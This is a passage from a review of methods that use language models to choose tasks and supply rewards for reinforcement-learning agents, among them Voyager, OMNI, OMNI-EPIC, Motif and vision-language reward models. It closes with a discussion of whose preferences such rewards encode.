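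Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with general methods for language-model agents that they had adapted to Minecraft. The baselines were instructed to explore the world and get as many items as possible, while Voyager's prompts contained detailed advice on choosing tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of Voyager's design from that of its more specific instructions.

Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, after 102 prompts, and a version without the skill library made none. Three runs are too few to draw conclusions about diamond tools.

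Voyager also made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, after 6 prompts instead of 92. AutoGPT's times varied so much that this ratio is very uncertain. Its three runs took 135 prompts on average to make an iron tool, with a standard deviation of 103. That much variation is impossible if all three finished within the stated limit of 160 prompts, so at least one run must have exceeded it.

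Wang and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of Voyager to see which ones mattered. In one test, they replaced GPT-4's curriculum with targets picked at random from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The number of items found fell by 93%, to about four. This is good evidence that order matters, since every target was obtainable. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 chooses well, because any sensible order would avoid asking for a diamond sword before a pickaxe. A hand-written curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, but it consisted of ten tasks leading to a diamond, so it was poorly suited to collecting dozens of items.

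Without self-verification, the number of items fell by 73%, to about 17. Part of this drop came from the test setup, because Voyager had no verdict to end a task early and spent four rounds on every task, so 160 prompts covered only 40 tasks. But 40 well-chosen tasks should have produced more than 17 items, so the verdict and its advice probably helped in other ways too.

The skill library mainly helped Voyager complete new tasks faster. In a new world with an empty inventory, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts at four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, and took about 20 prompts per attempt. Without the library, it still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but needed 26 to 36 prompts. AutoGPT failed every time on its own and succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library.

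These results depend on commands that handle most of the difficult control. A single command can find a block up to 32 blocks away, walk there and mine it. If the character dies, it comes back with its inventory intact. For this reason, Wang and colleagues didn't compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen image using a keyboard and mouse.

They also depend on what GPT-4 already knew about Minecraft. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how agents discover tools, divides a discovery such as getting rotten flesh from a zombie into three parts: seeing a zombie, recognising that it drops the flesh, and killing it. GPT-4 had probably read during training that zombies drop rotten flesh, whereas a new human player would have to find this out. In one worked example in Voyager's verification prompt, rotten flesh counts as proof that the character has killed a zombie. Voyager is therefore better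 evidence that a model can use its knowledge in a sensible order than that it can explore a world nobody has written about.

### Later skill libraries

Growing libraries have since spread to robotics. According to the review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the robotics system ASPIRE adds a repair to its shared library only after a fresh verifier has reproduced the success on the original task. This is stricter than Voyager, which requires only one favourable verdict. The review also describes Odyssey, a Minecraft agent that starts with 223 skills supplied by its developers. Without them, a small 8-billion-parameter model mostly failed to write working code.

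People still write most of the skills that language-model agents use, as *EvoSkill* (2026) points out. EvoSkill tries to automate this work by analysing an agent's failures and writing or revising skills in response.

### Adding sight to Voyager

In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) wanted Voyager to build things as well as collect them. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and added a screenshot from the character's viewpoint to the prompts for choosing tasks, writing code and checking results. They also removed the instructions against building and told the model to become the best builder in the world.

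Over 12 runs of 50 prompts each, VoyagerVision completed an average of 2.75 different structures. In a separate test, it attempted five set structures ten times each. GPT-4o judged 20 of the 50 attempts successful, and Smyth and Suglia confirmed 18 of them. The other two were pyramids, half of the four that GPT-4o had accepted. VoyagerVision built 12 of 25 structures correctly in flat worlds but only 6 of 25 on natural terrain, where the character often failed to find level ground.

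The wording of the task also seemed to matter. VoyagerVision built a staircase in six of ten attempts but a plain wall in only two. Smyth and Suglia suggest this is because the staircase prompt described the structure as three adjacent pillars of different heights, while the wall prompt had no similar description.

It isn't clear how much the screenshots contributed, because Smyth and Suglia didn't test the new building prompts without them. When they added screenshots to the original item-collecting task, performance hardly changed. Switching to GPT-4o made performance worse. The character needed 19 prompts on average to make a stone pickaxe, compared with 11 for the original Voyager. Smyth and Suglia think this may be because the prompts had been written to suit GPT-4.

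### How OMNI chooses tasks

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy by reinforcement learning. It gives the agent a task along with its observations and rewards it for completing the task. In the main experiments, the language model affects only how often the agent practises each task, not the reward.

Like MAGELLAN, OMNI favours tasks on which the agent is making learning progress. At regular intervals it tests the agent on every task and corrects the success rates for luck:

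(agent's success rate − success rate of random actions) / (1 − success rate of random actions).

If the agent succeeds 40% of the time and random actions succeed 20% of the time, the corrected rate is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. OMNI then keeps two running averages of this rate. The first, p_recent, follows new results fairly closely, and the second, p_gradual, lags behind it. Learning progress is the difference between them,

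LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).

The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 0.19, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as only 0.015. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the agent also returns to tasks it is starting to forget.

A task can show learning progress and still not be worth the time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging cutlery in slightly different ways. OMNI therefore has a language model sort the tasks into interesting and boring ones:

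1. OMNI takes the task with the highest success rate that it hasn't sorted yet and marks it as interesting.
2. The language model receives all the tasks marked as interesting so far, described as things the agent can do well. It decides which of the remaining tasks would be boring for such an agent.
3. OMNI repeats this until it has sorted every task.

If the agent is best at collecting wood, OMNI marks that task as interesting, and the language model marks collecting two or more pieces of wood as boring. The next task might then be placing a table.

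OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for three tasks with made-up success rates. It leaves out a step that rescales learning progress before sampling.

| Task | p_gradual | p_recent | Learning progress | Share of practice, progress only | Model's verdict | Share of practice, OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
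| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.192 | 43.5% | Interesting | 99.87% |
| Collect 6 wood | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 56.5% | Boring | 0.13% |
| Collect a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Interesting | 0% |

With learning progress alone, the agent would spend more than half of its time collecting wood, but with OMNI it does so about once in 770 attempts. The agent doesn't practice the diamond task yet, however interesting that task is, because it isn't making progress on it.

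### OMNI in Crafter

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, the game Du and colleagues had used for ELLM. They removed the game's survival elements and called the remaining 15 tasks interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks, which were repetitions such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely challenging tasks. The extremely challenging tasks were there only as distractions, and the agent automatically failed them.

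Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives the median results.

| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned, of the 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

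Learning progress accounts for most of the improvement over random choice, which is unsurprising when nine out of ten tasks are impossible. The model's judgments then add another five interesting tasks.

The researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, and their prompt showed GPT-3 how to make the same judgment. Each of the prompt's three worked examples names a task the agent can do and marks repetitions of it as boring, so GPT-3 mainly had to apply this pattern to other tasks. It did so well enough that OMNI performed almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own labels. But this result provides little evidence about whether GPT-3 would have considered the same tasks interesting without the examples.

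The results support the researchers' choice of labels. OMNI's agents learned about 68 of the boring tasks, compared with about 46 for agents that used learning progress alone, although they practised these tasks far less. An agent that has learned to gather wood for tools can presumably also gather seven pieces when asked, so practising the repetitions would have taught it little.

### Where the model's verdicts went wrong

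In another Crafter test, Zhang and colleagues added synonyms, so that "gather wood" and "collect wood" were separate tasks with the same goal. GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, as they would be to an English speaker, but the agent had no knowledge of language and couldn't tell that the two instructions meant the same thing. OMNI's agents learned 307 tasks, barely more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone, while agents trained with the researchers' labels learned 389. When Zhang and colleagues stated in the prompt that the agent didn't know which words were synonyms, OMNI did about as well as with the researchers' labels.

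Whether a task is worth learning depends on the agent as well as the task. The language model had evaluated the tasks as if the agent understood language the way people do, and someone had to notice and correct this.

OMNI's lead was less impressive in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made up of instructions such as picking up an object or opening a door. OMNI's agents learned eight tasks, while agents using learning progress alone learned four. Average success over all tasks was below 1% for every method.

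In a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks, GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. This check determined the reward. A task counted as learned if the agent's success rate was above 60%. After a million steps, the agent had learned 13 tasks, compared with two when tasks were chosen by learning progress and none when they were chosen at random.

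The two baselines drew their tasks from random combinations of up to ten steps, most of which were too hard, while GPT-4 could propose tasks as simple as finding the coffee machine. The difference may therefore come mostly from easier tasks rather than more interesting ones. GPT-4 also translated the baselines' random tasks from code into English, and the resulting instructions could be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the code requires a knife in the pot, but the instruction is to put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave.

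### Writing the environment too

OMNI's agents can only practise what their environment allows. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, have a language model write the environment as well. Their agent is a simulated R2-D2 robot that can move forwards and backwards, turn and jump. OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with three descriptions written by people, and repeats the following loop:

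1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it, including failed ones. From these, a language model proposes a new task that should be both interesting and learnable.
2. The model writes Python code for the task. The code creates the objects, specifies how they move, calculates the reward and decides when an attempt ends. A separate function checks for success. If the code doesn't run, the model has up to five tries to fix it.
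3. The model compares the finished task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task the robot has already learned.
5. If the robot succeeds, the task joins the archive as a success. If not, the model changes the environment or the reward and training starts again. After a set number of attempts, the task joins the archive as a failure.

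The novelty check in step 3 is needed because the model sees only a small part of the archive when it proposes a task, so it may repeat an old one. Faldor and colleagues also argue that models are often better at judging an idea than at coming up with one. They compare the check to searching the literature after having an idea for a paper.

In one of five OMNI-EPIC runs with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the novelty check rejected only one task. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, OMNI-EPIC combined the two into a harder bridge, which the robot also learned to cross. The robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

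These counts rely on success checks that the model wrote. In a study with 50 people, the checks agreed with human judgement 72.7% of the time. Errors in the checks could affect the rest of the run, because OMNI-EPIC builds new tasks and policies on earlier successes. Faldor and colleagues also tried vision-language models as judges and found them not accurate enough.

Faldor and colleagues tested the value of the archive and the model's judgment of what is interesting by removing each in turn. Both versions produced less varied tasks. They report this as statistically significant, but each version had only three runs, and an exact version of their test can't give a p-value below 0.05 when comparing two groups of three. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported significance suggests.

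The full system also did better on a second measure, the number of learned tasks that a language model rates as interesting compared with earlier ones. This measure favours OMNI-EPIC, because a similar judgement has already filtered its tasks. The experiments also don't show whether the growing archive leads to a more generally capable robot, because each policy was trained for a single task.

### Judging progress from video

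A measure of learning progress can miss that an agent is close to its first success. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning to peel an egg and may only need more practice. They suggest that a vision-language model could detect this.

In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) tried this with teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft. After each round of training, a small video model is given a recording of the team, the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and it recommends what to practise next. A separate program matches the recommendation to the most similar valid task.

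In one recording, the team had several units left against a single enemy, but its play broke down and it lost. Its win rate was 0% at that point, but the model recommended staying with the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. This is a single, favourable example, but Pantè and colleagues also found that their method produced better curricula than a version without video and than methods that score tasks numerically. Consulting the model took about 1% of the training time.

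Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays commercial video games using the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse. For most of its reinforcement learning, people explored the games and suggested tasks, and the developers kept those that a person could finish within a time limit. In a further stage, Google's model Gemini both proposes the tasks and scores the agent's attempts. This resembles Voyager's loop, except that the scores serve as rewards for training the agent itself.

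## How Motif turns a model's preferences into a reward

In SIMA 2, the agent's reward is Gemini's score for a whole attempt. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, tried this earlier with GPT-3 in much smaller games. Their prompt has four parts: a description of the game, what the user wants, a text version of the episode, and a question asking whether the episode fits what the user wants. A short program turns the answer into a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no. The user can give a definition or a few labelled examples, which are useful for traits like stubbornness in a negotiation that people recognise more easily than they define.

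Kwon and colleagues tested this in three kinds of game. In the ultimatum game, the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of some money. In the matrix games, two players each choose an action, and the wish is a well-known principle such as equal payoffs. In a negotiation game, the agent bargains in a particular style over books, hats and balls. The researchers also wrote an exact definition of each wish and used it to check the results.

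| Game | Correct rewards, comparison | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy, comparison | Agent's accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

The baseline for the ultimatum game and the negotiation is a small model trained on the same few examples. That model would have needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3 in the negotiation. The baseline for the matrix games is GPT-3 without the wish in its prompt. In the matrix games, the agents did better than their rewards because an agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome, while GPT-3 had to identify acceptable outcomes without including a wrong one.

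Ten people also chose a negotiating style of their own and labelled three example negotiations. They rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained on the opposite labels. The difference shows that the labels had an effect, though agents trained on opposite labels are a weak baseline.

A negotiation lasts at most 100 steps and needs one verdict. NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time, can take tens of thousands of steps to win, so one verdict at the end would be a very sparse reward. Judging every step, however, would take far too long. Zheng and colleagues' agent played 2 billion steps in about 20 hours. In that time, Llama 3.1 8B, running on its own graphics processor, labelled about 810,000 game messages. At that speed, labelling every step would take more than five years.

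### Motif's method

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, avoid this by collecting a language model's judgements in advance and training a small network to reproduce them. NetHack suits the method because 10 to 20% of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens.", which serves as a ready-made caption. Motif works as follows:

1. A standard agent trains on the game's score for a billion steps, in ten separate runs. Episodes saved along the way provide about 10 million observations, from which Motif draws 500,000 random pairs.
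2. Llama 2 70B reads the two messages in each pair. The prompt asks it to recall what it knows about NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the one more likely to mean progress, or neither. The prompt also recommends killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs.
3. A small neural network learns to give each message a number, so that the messages Llama chose tend to get higher numbers.
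4. Motif rescales these numbers, sets those below the median to zero and reduces the reward for messages that have already appeared in the episode.
5. PPO trains a new agent on this intrinsic reward, either alone or together with the game's own reward.

Motif doesn't require Llama to choose actions or understand the map. It also never runs Llama on the new agent's play, so training the agent for longer doesn't increase the computation Llama uses.

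### From choices to numbers

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which also produced the rankings in the Gran Turismo system. If the network gives messages a and b the numbers r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that Llama chooses a is

P(a ≻ b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the choice Llama made. For one pair, the loss is

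- −ln P(a ≻ b) if Llama chose a;
- −ln P(b ≻ a) if Llama chose b;
- the average of these two if it chose neither.

Suppose the network gives 1.5 to "The door opens." and −0.5 to "It's solid stone." The predicted probability that Llama chooses the door is 4.48/(4.48 + 0.61) = 0.88. If Llama does choose the door, the loss is 0.13 and training hardly changes the numbers. If Llama chooses the stone, the loss is 2.13 and training moves the two numbers much closer together. If Llama chooses neither, the loss is 1.13. The loss in this last case would be lowest, at 0.69, if both messages had the same number.

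Each common message appears in many pairs, so an occasional odd choice by Llama has little effect. The network reads the message letter by letter and can also score messages that Llama never judged.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two numbers. If 1 were added to every message's number, the numbers would fit Llama's choices equally well, but the agent would get extra reward for every step it stayed alive. The comparisons don't determine where zero should be, so Motif has to set it separately. It subtracts the average, divides by the standard deviation and sets everything below the median to zero. The cutoff also removes some noise, but it discards information about bad events. For example, messages about kicking the player's kitten rank near the bottom, but the agent loses no reward for them.

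The intrinsic reward for a message m is then

r_int(m) = r(m)/N(m)³ if r(m) is at or above the threshold, and 0 otherwise,

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. If the rescaled number for "The door opens." is 1.2, the first door pays 1.2, the second 1.2/8 = 0.15 and the third 1.2/27 = 0.04. Even opening doors forever would pay only 1.44 in total, so the agent has little to gain from repetition. When Klissarov and colleagues left out this division, the agent got stuck in endless loops. It kept seeking out armour and weapons, which Llama had favoured, although none of its available actions could use them.

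Finally, PPO maximises the weighted sum

r_total = α₁r_int + α₂r,

where r is the game's own reward. Klissarov and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1. They set α₂ to 0.1 when r was the score, and to 10 for tasks that pay 50 for reaching a goal. In those tasks, the goal adds 500 to the total and the first open door adds 0.12. The intrinsic reward can guide the agent towards the goal but is far too small to compete with it.

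### What Motif achieved

Agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Training on both gave the highest score. Agents trained on the score alone went down into the dungeon quickly and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience.

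This result is less surprising given that the prompt listed things that raise the score. However, the intrinsic reward alone also worked well with a prompt that gave no such hints. Motif also had the advantage of messages from a billion extra steps of play by agents trained on the score. The quality of that play doesn't seem to matter much. Performance dropped only slightly when Klissarov and colleagues kept only pairs from episodes that scored 700 or less, which left around 100,000 pairs. It collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400, but this also left far fewer pairs, so either the weaker play or the smaller dataset could be the cause.

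Motif made clear progress on two tasks that reward the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents that also received a novelty bonus from random network distillation (RND). On the easier task of reaching the second level, RND learned more slowly than Motif but eventually did better.

The paper's appendix qualifies the result for the fourth level, because it tests three more baselines and some of them did make gains there. Two of the three were novelty methods that, according to the main text, did no better than RND. So the gains may have come from the third, which gave every message a reward of 1 and used no language model. If so, part of Motif's progress on that task comes from rewarding new messages regardless of their content.

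Motif succeeded about 30% of the time on the hardest task, finding a character called the Oracle, while every baseline failed. But its agents mostly did this by eating a hallucinogen that made another monster look like the Oracle.

Klissarov and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Agents trained with larger models succeeded more often on the third-level task, and those trained with the largest did much better than the others on the Oracle task. Zheng and colleagues later ran Motif with Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on the score and Oracle tasks. Perhaps the smaller Llama 3.1 model already had enough knowledge to judge such short messages. Some knowledge of the game is necessary, and older models can lack it. FLAN-T5 XXL, for example, described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

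### Rewards that anticipate

Many of the messages with the highest rewards are about exploration, such as opening a door, finding a hidden passage or pushing a boulder out of the way. Motif rewards the agent for opening a door, while a novelty bonus rewards it for seeing what is behind the door. With a novelty bonus, the agent therefore has to learn that opening the door led to the reward. Because Motif rewards the earlier step, Klissarov and colleagues compare Motif's reward to a value function, which gives the return an agent can expect from each state.

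The optimal value function is also the ideal potential for reward shaping, but Motif's reward isn't potential-based. Motif gives less reward each time a message is repeated, but it never subtracts reward it has already given. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged therefore doesn't apply. Instead, dividing by N³ keeps the agent from looping to collect more reward.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tested the comparison more directly in a follow-up, *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. They trained a reward on a language model's preferences in a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The reward rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. Agents trained with this reward learned the task in far fewer steps than agents rewarded only for reaching the goal. In three other environments, the preference-based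 reward became more strongly correlated with the agent's own value function as the agent improved. In the word game Wordle, it matched the value function of a near-optimal policy almost perfectly.

This is good evidence that the model's preferences can anticipate success, at least in familiar settings. The model was following its prompt, which asked which observation showed more progress. But it could judge progress without being able to play. When GPT-4o chose the actions itself, it did poorly everywhere except on a set of web tasks. In a separate test, a language model was also fairly bad at predicting an action's result.

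Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues also compared four ways of getting a reward from a model: preferences between pairs, a number for each observation, reward code, and similarity between embeddings. Only preferences worked in all four environments, which included NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Asking for a number worked nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Reward code depended on having suitable variables, and embedding similarity did worst overall.

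### Labelling while the agent plays

Motif needs a varied collection of messages before it can start, and getting one in NetHack required an agent trained on the game's score. ONI, built by Zheng and colleagues, doesn't need a collection in advance. While the agent trains, a language model on a separate machine labels the newest messages as helpful or unhelpful. The agent doesn't wait for the labels and keeps 80 to 95% of its normal speed.

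The simplest version of ONI stores the labels in a table. A message labelled helpful gets a reward of 1, and an unhelpful or not yet labelled message gets 0. A second version trains a classifier on the labels, so it can also score new messages. A third uses preferences between pairs of messages, as Motif does. All three reduce the reward for repeated messages.

The classifier matched Motif on the score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but did somewhat worse on the Oracle task. The table often did nearly as well, probably because the same messages keep coming up early in the game. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, the table did much worse but the classifier did about as well as before. Preferences had no significant advantage over the simple labels. This differs from the comparison by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, perhaps because a model can sort messages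 into helpful and unhelpful more reliably than it can rate each one numerically.

Zheng and colleagues built a simplified version of ELLM that rates each message by adding up its word vectors and comparing the sum with the goal. On these standard tasks, it did nearly as well as Motif and ONI, but it failed completely without the counting rule that reduces the reward for repeated messages. That rule therefore seems at least as important here as the language model.

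The language model mattered more when the goal was specific. One goal was to collect gold without killing monsters, and another was to kill monsters without collecting gold. ONI's agents behaved differently for the two goals, while the simplified ELLM produced almost identical agents, as one might expect from a method that ignores word order.

A prompt can also replace the counting rule. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues showed the model two sequences of observations instead of two single observations and told it to avoid repetition. This worked about as well as counting, but only if the model kept giving new preferences during training and the reward also depended on earlier observations. Performance collapsed when the preferences were collected in advance.

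### Separate rewards for separate skills

A single reward is awkward for a task like finding food in one part of the dungeon and then travelling to another. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) divided such tasks into skills. They described five skills in words: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers, and using altars to check whether items are cursed. Llama 3.1 70B gave preferences for each skill, and Motif's method turned each set of preferences into a reward.

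The messages alone didn't contain enough information for this, so the model also received the dungeon level, the player's experience level and what had changed over the previous 100 steps. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote code that determines when each skill can start and when it should stop. For a new task, the same model writes a program that switches between the trained skills, and the agent needs no further training.

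| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the task | Task reward plus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi, where the Oracle lives | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also had some success on three multi-stage tasks. In one, the agent had to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then reach Delphi. MaestroMotif succeeded 7.9% of the time, while the other language-based methods never did.

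The skills had to be trained together, because most of them failed to develop when the agent practised each in separate episodes. A trading skill can't improve if the agent never survives long enough to meet a shopkeeper, and the exploring skill can help it reach one. The researchers also contributed much of the solution, since they chose both the skills and the test tasks, which include trading with shopkeepers and checking for cursed items. The results show that a model can build skills when given a good list of them, but don't show that it could have come up with the list itself.

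### From messages to images

Most environments don't provide text descriptions, so Motif's approach needs a captioner or a model that can judge images directly. The simplest image-based reward resembles ELLM's. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP, a model that produces similar embeddings for an image and a sentence that describes it. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current camera image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

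A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses this way, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate on each. It put its hands on its hips successfully 64% of the time, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. One of the researchers judged the videos, which came from the best of four training runs, so the rates probably overstate how well the method works.

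The reward also depended on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt successfully 36% of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position then raised it to 100%.

The humanoid always learned to kneel when the reward came from the largest of four CLIP models, and never did with the three smaller ones. But the rewards agreed better with human labels at every increase in model size. A gradual improvement in the reward can therefore cause a sudden change in what the agent learns, and it would have been hard to predict at which size this would happen.

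Similarity scores are often noisy, so *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with preferences between images. A vision-language model describes how well each of two images meets the goal, then uses these descriptions to pick one. If the model finds no difference, the system discards the pair, whereas Motif would use the pair to bring the two rewards closer together. The system alternates between training the reward network and training the policy, so new comparisons come from the agent's current behavior. Each time the reward changes, the system recalculates the rewards for the agent's past experience.

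Wang, Sun and colleagues used this on seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth, which would be hard to caption because so many points on the cloth can move. The preferences led to better policies than CLIP similarity or scores between 0 and 1 from the same kind of model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a method that trains the policy directly on the model's preferences, without a reward network.

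### Scoring a robot's progress

A preference shows which of two images is further along, but not how much of the task is left. Recent work on robots often has the model estimate the percentage completed instead. *SOLE-R1* (2026) prints a typical prompt for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which includes the previous and current camera images and the model's previous estimate. The model is told that this estimate may be wrong, that progress can go down as well as up, and that it should choose a lower number if unsure.

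A model can understand a video without being able to express its judgement as a number. An earlier method called GVL shows a model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each. The shuffling prevents the model from simply giving increasing numbers. GVL works much better with Gemini than with open models, which *TOPReward* (2026) attributes partly to the open models' trouble with following instructions and writing numbers. *TOPReward* therefore calculates its scores from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, with one score for each of the video's progressively longer opening stretches.

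Other groups train a model specifically to judge progress. According to *ProcVLM* (2026), Robometer starts from the open model Qwen3-VL and learns from progress and success labels for individual frames and from comparisons between recordings. Robo-Dopamine predicts how much progress occurs between two moments and combines these predictions into a reward. ProgressLM writes out its reasoning before giving a score, according to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026).

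An easy way to label progress is to use the time elapsed in a recording of a successful attempt, so that the frame halfway through counts as 50%. A model trained only on such recordings may learn that later frames mean more progress. If a robot drops a cup three seconds into a ten-second attempt and then waves its empty gripper, progress measured by elapsed time still reaches 90% after nine seconds. ProcVLM's evaluation makes this shortcut less useful by showing models clips of 1 to 16 frames, typically covering about a second, without the rest of the recording. *Event2Reward* (2026) addresses the problem in training by using elapsed time only for successful expert recordings and adding comparisons between moments within both successful and failed attempts.

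Models without special training also tend to rate failed attempts as making progress. *D&A* (2026) attributes this partly to an assumption that the robot will succeed, and reports that asking a leading model for a score produces little more than a judgment of success or failure. Its method has the model first describe what happens in the scene, then score that description against explicit criteria. This gives partial credit more accurately and lowers the scores of failed attempts. The method needs no robot data for training, yet it matches or beats reward models that do, and its scores also worked as rewards for reinforcement learning.

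## Whose preferences end up in the reward

When a model scores a robot's progress, its standard for a finished task becomes part of the reward. Almost everyone agrees on when a cup has been picked up, but people disagree about when a room is tidy, and the robot will learn whichever version of tidy earns the higher score.

The broader worry about model-written rewards rests on four premises:

1. A reward function encodes the preferences of whoever designs it.
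2. Language models carry the preferences of the people who wrote their training text and of the companies that trained them.
3. A language model that writes or supplies a reward passes these preferences on to the agent.
4. Automation spreads the result to many agents, while fewer people check each reward.

If all four hold, the tastes of a fairly small group could shape the behaviour of a very large number of agents.

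### What hand-written rewards already contain

Hand-written rewards are less deliberate than the first premise implies. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the participants wrote rewards that failed to encode the task, so those rewards reflected mistakes as well as preferences.

NetHack's score has a similar problem. The player starts the game with a pet that helps kill monsters and pick up objects. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the player to kill for points. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Probably nobody who worked on the score wanted this.

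Agents trained only on Motif's reward killed their pet 33.4% of the time, and still scored higher. Klissarov and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama's preferences match human intuition, since most people wouldn't kill the pet unless the game forced them to. But because of Motif's cutoff, an agent loses nothing by attacking its pet. It may simply have had less reason to attack than an agent that earns points for it. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how often an agent kills its pet when it has nothing to gain or lose. The 33.4% figure is also very uncertain, with a margin of 25 percentage points either way.

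Whatever the cause, the model's reward led to behaviour that most players would probably prefer. The fair comparison for a model-written reward is therefore a real hand-written one, which also reflects the preferences of the person who wrote it and has unintended effects.

### Means and ends

Much of what a language model adds to a reward is knowledge of how to achieve goals, not a preference about which goals to pursue. For example, the fact that keys open doors is equally useful to a homeowner and a burglar, though they would disagree about which doors to open.

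An experiment by Klissarov and colleagues helps separate means from ends. They changed the instruction in Motif's prompt to produce three agents with different aims. Each instruction also listed things Llama should never prefer. The table compares each agent with one whose prompt contained no advice about the game.

| Agent | What Llama should prefer | What Llama should never prefer | Change (95% interval) |
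|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Maximising gold | Scoring in other ways, such as combat, or going down | +106% gold (64 to 157%) |
| Descender | Going down as far as possible | Scoring through combat, or collecting any gold | +17% descents (9 to 26%) |
| Monster Slayer | Engaging in combat | Collecting any gold, or going down | +150% kills (140 to 161%) |

One short instruction was enough to change what the agents pursued. The Descender changed least, perhaps because Llama already treated going down as a main goal of NetHack and the comparison agent often went down anyway.

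The researchers also listed the messages that rose furthest in the rankings under each instruction. Messages about picking up gold rose for the Gold Collector but not for the Descender. Two messages about doors rose for both, presumably because a closed door may hide either gold or stairs. The instructions therefore changed Llama's goals but left its knowledge of how to reach them much the same.

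For the Monster Slayer, one of the messages whose reward rose most was the game's question about whether to really attack the little dog. With the default prompt, messages about hurting pets had been among the lowest rewarded. The instruction recommended combat without making an exception for pets, which was enough to override whatever protection the default prompt had given them. The researchers report this change in the reward, but not how often the Monster Slayer killed its dog.

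The prompt without advice doesn't mention gold, monsters or stairs. It instructs Llama to recall the goal of NetHack and then compare two messages. Agents trained on the resulting reward still played well, so Llama must have supplied reasonable goals where the user gave none, drawing on what people had written about the game. For NetHack, this is close to looking up the rules, because the game has an official objective and a score.

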